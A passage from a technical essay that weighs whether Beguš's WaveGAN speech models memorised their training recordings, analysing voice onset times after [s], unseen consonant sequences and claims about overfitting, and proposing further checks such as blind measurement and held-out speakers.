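| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | About 300,000 | 833 hours |

These figures also assume that the outputs are drawn independently from the conditions of interest. Suppose a model copies whenever it receives one of a few prompts, which together make up 1 in 1,000 requests. A sample of 3,000 outputs, each from a different randomly chosen request, has a 95% chance of including a copy. If the 3,000 outputs instead come from 30 randomly chosen requests, with 100 outputs for each, the chance is only 3%.

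Like automatic searches, judges raise false alarms, so they should check each report of copying by listening to the output and its suspected source together.

Most importantly, the calculation assumes the judge would recognise every copy. As with an imperfect search, the upper limit has to be divided by the share of copies the judge recognises. If the judge misses nine copies out of ten, the upper limit for 3,000 outputs rises from 0.1% to 1%. Finding a copy that appears once in 100,000 outputs would then take about three million outputs instead of 300,000.

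Researchers can estimate the share of copies that judges recognise by planting known copies among the samples. If judges find 18 of 20, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 99%. At the cautious value of 68%, finding no copies in 3,000 samples gives an upper limit of about 0.15% on the copying rate. A judge who has never heard the training recordings and has no search results to compare might recognise none of the copies, in which case finding no copies even in 300,000 samples would set no limit.

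## The checks applied to a speech network that produced unseen sound sequences

The GAN that Beguš trained on English consonants in 2020 is useful for applying these checks together, because the paper describes the training data in detail and reports several kinds of output that never occurred in it. Beguš took these outputs as evidence that the network had not simply memorised its recordings.

### The training data and the network

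In English, the puff of air after [p], [t] and [k] gives words such as "pit" a longer voice onset time (VOT) than "spit". This pattern is not easy to learn from sound alone, because a short, nearly silent closure separates the [s] from the release it affects.

Beguš cut 5,463 clips from TIMIT, in which 630 American speakers read ten sentences each. Of these clips, 4,930 contained a stop consonant and a vowel from the start of a word, and 533 contained [s], a stop and a vowel. Beguš gives their VOTs in milliseconds:

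| Consonant | Average without [s] | Longest without [s] | Average after [s] | Longest after [s] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [p] | 49.6 | 115.5 | 19.4 | 49.2 |
| [t] | 55.2 | 130.0 | 25.6 | 65.0 |
| [k] | 67.5 | 153.1 | 30.1 | 55.0 |

The two conditions overlap, partly because the puff of air is weaker before unstressed vowels.

The network was a WaveGAN that took 100 random numbers as input. Beguš analysed it after 12,255 training steps, or about 716 passes through the clips. This was the first of five checkpoints with outputs clear enough to measure. An early checkpoint suited the study, which aimed to compare the network with children who are still learning to speak.

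Beguš then inspected 2,000 outputs and measured the VOT in all 156 that contained [s], a stop and a vowel. For comparison, he measured it in 158 outputs without [s].

### Voice onset times after [s]

The network learned the English contrast, but in a weaker form. The table shows average VOTs in milliseconds, with the training averages weighted by the number of clips for each consonant:

| | Without [s] | After [s] | Ratio |
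|---|---|---|---|
| Training clips | 59.3 | 25.4 | 2.34 |
| Outputs | 61.5 | 38.7 | 1.59 |

The contrast in the outputs is far too large to be due to chance, with a t statistic of −9.17. The main text gives −78.34, but according to the supplement that value belongs to another term in the statistical model.

However, the contrast is no evidence against copying. A network that replayed its training clips would show the same contrast, and more strongly.

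More surprisingly, 19 of the 156 outputs with [s], or 12.2%, had a VOT above 65.5 milliseconds, the longest that Beguš found after [s] in the training clips. The three longest were about 109, 84 and 82 milliseconds. A few values above the training maximum would be normal even for a perfect model. If the outputs and the 533 clips came from one distribution, each output would have a 1 in 534 chance of exceeding every clip, so about 0.3 of the 156 outputs (156/534) would be expected to do so. The chance of 19 or more would be less than one in a trillion. Clips from the same speaker are not fully independent, but that could not explain such a large gap.

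The 19 outputs therefore differ from the training clips, which rules out a network that only copies whole clips. But they differ by breaking the English rule, which shows that the network had not fully learned it.

The errors may have arisen because the network sometimes gave outputs with [s] a VOT typical of clips without [s]. Suppose it did this in a third of its outputs with [s] and followed the rule in the rest. If VOTs follow bell curves with the averages and spreads that Beguš reports, about 34% of that third would exceed the training maximum of 65.5 milliseconds. Overall, 11% of the outputs with [s] would exceed the maximum, and their average VOT would be 36 milliseconds. The observed figures are close, at 12% and 39 milliseconds.

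Even the longest VOT, 109 milliseconds, is within the range of the training clips without [s]. The network may therefore have joined an [s] from a clip that has one to a stop and vowel from a clip that doesn't. The combination would be new even if both parts were near-copies, as with image models that build mosaics from training patches.

Another finding in the paper fits this explanation. When Beguš gradually changed one of the input numbers to make the [s] fade, a puff of air often appeared in its place. Outputs near the changeover could easily contain both, like the in-between outputs of diffusion models. If so, the 19 outputs should tend to have a weak or short [s]. Plotting the loudness and length of the [s] against the VOT could test this.

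### Measuring the clips and outputs in the same way

People who speak slowly lengthen every sound, so Beguš also divided each VOT by the length of the [s] before it. The highest ratio in the training clips was 0.77, and all the others were below 0.69. The three outputs with the longest VOTs had ratios of 1.91, 1.40 and 0.89, and Beguš lists five more between 1.46 and 1.79.

The ratio corrects for slow speech, but a very short [s] can also make it high. A VOT of 36 milliseconds after a 20-millisecond [s] gives a ratio of 1.8, although 36 milliseconds is well within the training range. A high ratio is therefore most convincing when the VOT is also unusually long.

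The training maximum of 0.77 comes from a clip that Beguš remeasured. With TIMIT's original labels, the clip's ratio was 1.17. Beguš notes in a footnote that the highest output ratio, 1.91, exceeds both figures. Six of the other seven ratios listed in the paper do too. The remaining one, 0.89, exceeds 0.77 but not 1.17, so whether it falls outside the training range depends on which measurement is used.

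The new measurement may well be more accurate, but the paper describes no similar recheck of the extreme outputs. Labelling errors are especially common among extreme values, so correcting them in only one of the two sets biases the comparison. Here, lowering the training maximum made the outputs look more unusual.

The two sets of VOTs were also measured using slightly different definitions. TIMIT's annotators measured from the release of the stop to the start of the vowel. Beguš measured the outputs from the release to the start of regular vibration with clear formants. In a noisy output, the formants may become clear only after the vibration starts, which would lengthen the measured VOT.

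The difference in measuring probably explains only a small part of the gap in voice onset time (VOT). A constant measuring difference would lengthen VOT equally with and without [s], but average VOT in the outputs exceeded that in the training data by only about 2 milliseconds without [s] and by 13 milliseconds after [s]. The measuring difference could explain more of the gap if the outputs with [s] were noisier than those without it.

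Beguš also trained the network on 47 clips for which TIMIT's labels gave no separate VOT, and left them out of the measurements. If any of these clips contained [s] and a long VOT, the true training maximum would be higher than 65.5 milliseconds.

### Missing and added consonants

Some outputs contained sound sequences absent from the training clips. In a few, a vowel followed [s] directly, as in "sit", although every training clip with [s] had a stop between the [s] and the vowel. Others had two stops before the vowel, apparently [p] and [t]. Beguš estimates that about two in 3,000 outputs had a missing or added consonant, which is too few to give a precise rate.

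Beguš inspected every training clip with [s] by hand to check that none lacked the stop. All contained a closure and a release. The shortest closure lasted 9.2 milliseconds and the shortest VOT 9.4. Clips with [st] are the most likely to cause confusion, because the tongue position is similar for both sounds and the noise of the [s] can continue through a short closure. Beguš accepts that such clips may have been the basis for the unseen sequence. But the noise in these clips falls and then rises again at the release of the [t], and the published outputs show no such dip.

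This makes it unlikely that the outputs without a stop are copies of a single clip, but they could still be artifacts. A closure of 9.2 milliseconds takes up only about 150 of the 16,384 samples in an output, and a network that blurred such a short gap would turn [st] into [s]. In that case, closure lengths in other outputs should range continuously down to zero. A clear break between the shortest closures and zero would make it more likely that the network dropped the consonant as a unit. Evaluators can't use the resynthesis control here because WaveGAN has no encoder.

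The unseen sequence appeared at more than one checkpoint, since one of the two published examples comes from a later one, after 16,715 steps. But chance resemblance is hard to rule out. Beguš could not analyse 8 of the first 175 outputs. At that rate, about 137 of 3,000 outputs would be unclear, and a few malformed outputs could resemble a plausible syllable by accident.

Beguš considered whether the network had learned its two-stop outputs from recording noise, since TIMIT recordings sometimes contain noise during closures. The published outputs look different from that noise because they contain two separate releases, each followed by a puff of air, with a short silence in between. The two releases also have different spectra, which suggests two different consonants.

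This is good evidence against closure noise, but the clips could contain a real second consonant. Beguš cut them from continuous speech, and according to the supplement, TIMIT's labels are occasionally misaligned. If the cut before "talking" in "stop talking" came slightly too early, the clip would start with the release of [p], followed by [t] and a vowel, which is the same sequence as in the outputs. The most likely source of this sequence is among the 4,930 clips without [s], but the complete manual inspection covered only the 533 clips with it.

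Of the two unseen sequences, [s] followed by a vowel starts many English words, while a pronounced [pt] starts none. The training clips contained neither, so the network could not have learned that only one is possible in English. Its outputs with [s] directly before a vowel match English, but this may be a coincidence.

### Whether new outputs rule out overfitting

Beguš describes the outputs that break the training patterns as "the best evidence against overfitting". The paper defines overfitting in a GAN as the generator learning to replicate its training data fully. The argument holds for this strict definition, because a network that only replayed training clips could not produce a VOT of 109 milliseconds after [s].

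These results would hold however many of the network's other outputs were near-copies of its training data. The 19 outputs with a long VOT are less than 1% of the 2,000 that Beguš inspected, and missing and added consonants are rarer still. A model can copy some examples and generate others badly, and the two kinds of output can cancel out in an average distance.

Beguš also relies on earlier findings that GANs generally do not overfit. *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks* (Adlam, Weill and Kapoor, 2019) is one source, and it studied the same type of GAN objective. Adlam and colleagues scored the generators with FID and with a discriminator that had played no part in training them, and found no overfitting by either measure. But they used three image collections with at least nine times as many examples as the speech study, and FID cannot reliably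 detect copying.

In *When Do GANs Replicate?*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021) later trained two GANs, BigGAN and StyleGAN2, on photographs of faces, flowers and bedrooms. They found that the percentage of copies fell exponentially as the training sets became larger and more complex. If the percentage halved with every 1,000 added examples, for example, a set of 5,463 would lead to about 37 times less copying than a set of 270. The rate for speech could be very different, so results from large image collections can't establish how much copying to expect with a few thousand clips.

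Some evidence favours Beguš. Aila and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia note that with too little data it is typically the discriminator that overfits, after which training breaks down. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) trained GANs on artificial points in three clusters and found that smaller training sets led to outputs farther from the training data. A small training set can therefore make a GAN produce bad outputs instead of copies. But those outputs would be new because the network had failed to learn, so they would be no better than copies as evidence of generalisation.

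### The follow-up with 270 recordings

The question matters even more for a second experiment. In *Local and non-local dependency learning and emergence of rule-like representations* (2020), Beguš trained a WaveGAN on only 270 recordings of made-up words, all read by one woman. The words followed two rules:

- **Vowel harmony.** The vowel of a prefix depends on the next vowel, so "lino" becomes "enlino" but "lor" becomes "onlor".
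- **Devoicing.** Consonants such as [b] and [z] lose their voicing after a prefix, so "balu" becomes "ompalu".

Training lasted 20,990 steps, or about 24,877 passes through the recordings. Beguš then transcribed 200 random outputs and could identify the sounds in 187. Of these, 78 were sound combinations absent from the training data. Fifteen of the 78 broke vowel harmony and the other 63 followed all the rules. Beguš concludes that GANs don't overfit even with training sets this small.

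The GAN was trained under conditions in which other models tend to copy. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) found complete copies from diffusion models trained on 300 and 3,000 images, while the closest matches for a model trained on 30,000 were similar but not identical. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) summarises more recent evidence that copying is more likely with small or uniform training sets and generally increases with longer training. Neither result proves that this GAN copied, but both are good reasons to check.

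Besides the 78 new combinations, 109 outputs (58%) match a training word. An evaluator looking for near-copies should start with these. Beguš notes that some outputs are phonetically very similar to training items and shows one beside the corresponding recording. Two readings of a word by the same person also sound alike, so the similarity may not come from copying. To get a baseline, the same speaker would have to read the words again. If the outputs were much closer to the original recordings than the second readings were, the network would probably have memorised the recordings.

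Even the 78 new combinations could be damaged copies of training words. For example, the output "dino" differs from the closest training word, "deno", by a single vowel. If the network copied training words of five sounds each but got each sound wrong 10% of the time, the chance of at least one error in a word would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and most errors would create an unseen word. The observed share of new combinations is 42%.

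Beguš replies, with good reason, that the errors are not random. All 187 outputs had one of the word shapes found in the training data, and none started with [m] or [n], just as no unprefixed training word did. Random damage would have broken some of these patterns.

But damage that mostly affected vowels could turn training words into new ones without breaking any rule about consonants or word shape. In a larger sample of 500 outputs, 23% of the prefixed words broke vowel harmony, while only 3 of 168 broke the devoicing rule, so the network was evidently less accurate with vowels than with voicing.

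As training continued, some of the network's new words changed into other new words, while others turned into training words. Beguš fed the same random numbers into the network at several checkpoints. One output changed from "zilo" to "sulo", "fulo" and finally "thulo", none of which occurred in training. In another series, an unseen word became a training word. In the experiment that produced "start", a related network combined "water" and "oily" into "watery", but Beguš found that the same inputs gave "water" or "oily" after more training. Some new words may therefore result from incomplete training and disappear as it continues.

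### The parallel with children's speech

The best argument for taking the violations seriously is that people make similar errors. Beguš cites a 1980 study by Bond and Wilson of children who could already pronounce [s] followed by a stop. Their VOTs were shorter after [s] on average, as in adult speech, but the longest single VOT in the study occurred after [s]. Children also sometimes drop the stop after [s], which gives the same sequence as the network's outputs without a stop. In an experiment that provoked slips of the tongue, German speakers who wrongly inserted an [s]-like sound kept the long VOT in 34% of cases.

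This makes it less likely that the outputs are meaningless noise. It may also help explain children's errors, which could come from poor control of the tongue or from not having learned the rule. The network has no tongue, so if it makes the same errors, incomplete learning alone could be enough to produce them.

The parallel with child speech is weaker evidence about copying or generalisation. Blending two kinds of clip would also lengthen voice onset times after [s], even if children make the error for a different reason. Beguš looked for parallels after seeing the outputs, and child speech, second-language learning, speech disorders and slips of the tongue offer many chances to find one.

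The most common childhood simplification is to drop the [s], but the experiment could not detect this in the network because an output that had lost its [s] would look like an ordinary clip without one. The [s] appeared in 7.1% of 3,800 outputs, compared with 9.8% of the training clips, so the network may sometimes have dropped it or may have produced too few words of the type that contains it.

The follow-up includes a more direct comparison with people. Beguš taught 333 adults the same made-up words and had them choose between two prefixed forms of new ones. They chose the form with vowel harmony in an estimated 58% to 69% of cases, while 77% of the network's prefixed outputs had it. Beguš calls the comparison superficial because the paper does not claim that people and networks learn sound patterns in the same way. The adults already spoke English and heard the recordings only once.

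The network that produced "watery" also produced "sear", which Beguš traced to some training recordings of "year" that contain noise resembling [s]. He found no similar explanation for "watery" in the recordings. Repeating this check for every unseen sequence would shorten the list of new outputs and make it more convincing.

### Checks that would decide the matter

Several open questions about the first experiment need only modest additional work:

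| Question | Check | Result that would favour the simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Are the long VOTs real? | Mix outputs with training clips and have several phoneticians measure them without knowing the source | The long VOTs disappear or also occur in the clips |
| Is the missing stop an artifact? | Measure the closures in all outputs with [s], and retrain with a different network design | Closures shrink gradually to zero, or the effect disappears with the new design |
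| Did the second stop come from badly cut clips? | Search the 4,930 clips without [s] for an earlier release, then retrain without those clips | The search finds such clips, and two stops no longer occur in the outputs |
| Are the violations a stage of training? | Train several networks with different seeds and follow them for longer | The violations fade, or appear with only one seed |

Even if these explanations were ruled out, the network could still have copied its training data. To check, the evaluator has to search the training clips for near-copies of a random sample of outputs, including ordinary-looking ones. The search should compare the [s] and the rest of the syllable both separately and together, in case the network combined parts of different clips.

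Copying may be harder to detect when a word is repeated in the training data. Beguš reports that TIMIT contains 632 recordings of "carry", about one per speaker. If their first syllables are among the training clips, almost any output resembling "ca" will have a close neighbour. The usual distance ratio could therefore miss a copy, as it does with duplicates. A better baseline is the distance from new speakers' recordings of "carry" to the same training clips.

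To get that baseline, the evaluator would have to retrain the network without some of the speakers. They could choose the held-out speakers at random, then shuffle the group labels between whole speakers to test whether the outputs resemble the training group more closely.

The held-out recordings also allow a check with an independent critic, a new discriminator that the generator never trains against. *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017) used one to estimate how far generated images were from the training, validation and test sets. The images were much closer to the training set than to the other two, which revealed overfitting. A similar gap for the speech network would show that it overfits its training clips, but not which ones it copied.

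The follow-up is easier to investigate because its trained models and outputs are public and there are only 270 recordings to compare. Beguš also included 36 words only without a prefix, so their prefixed forms can't be copies of a recording. An evaluator could compare how often the network produces those forms with the right vowel and consonant with how often it produces equally similar words that break the rules. If the correct forms were clearly more common across several training runs, that would be better evidence of generalisation than the total of 78 new combinations.
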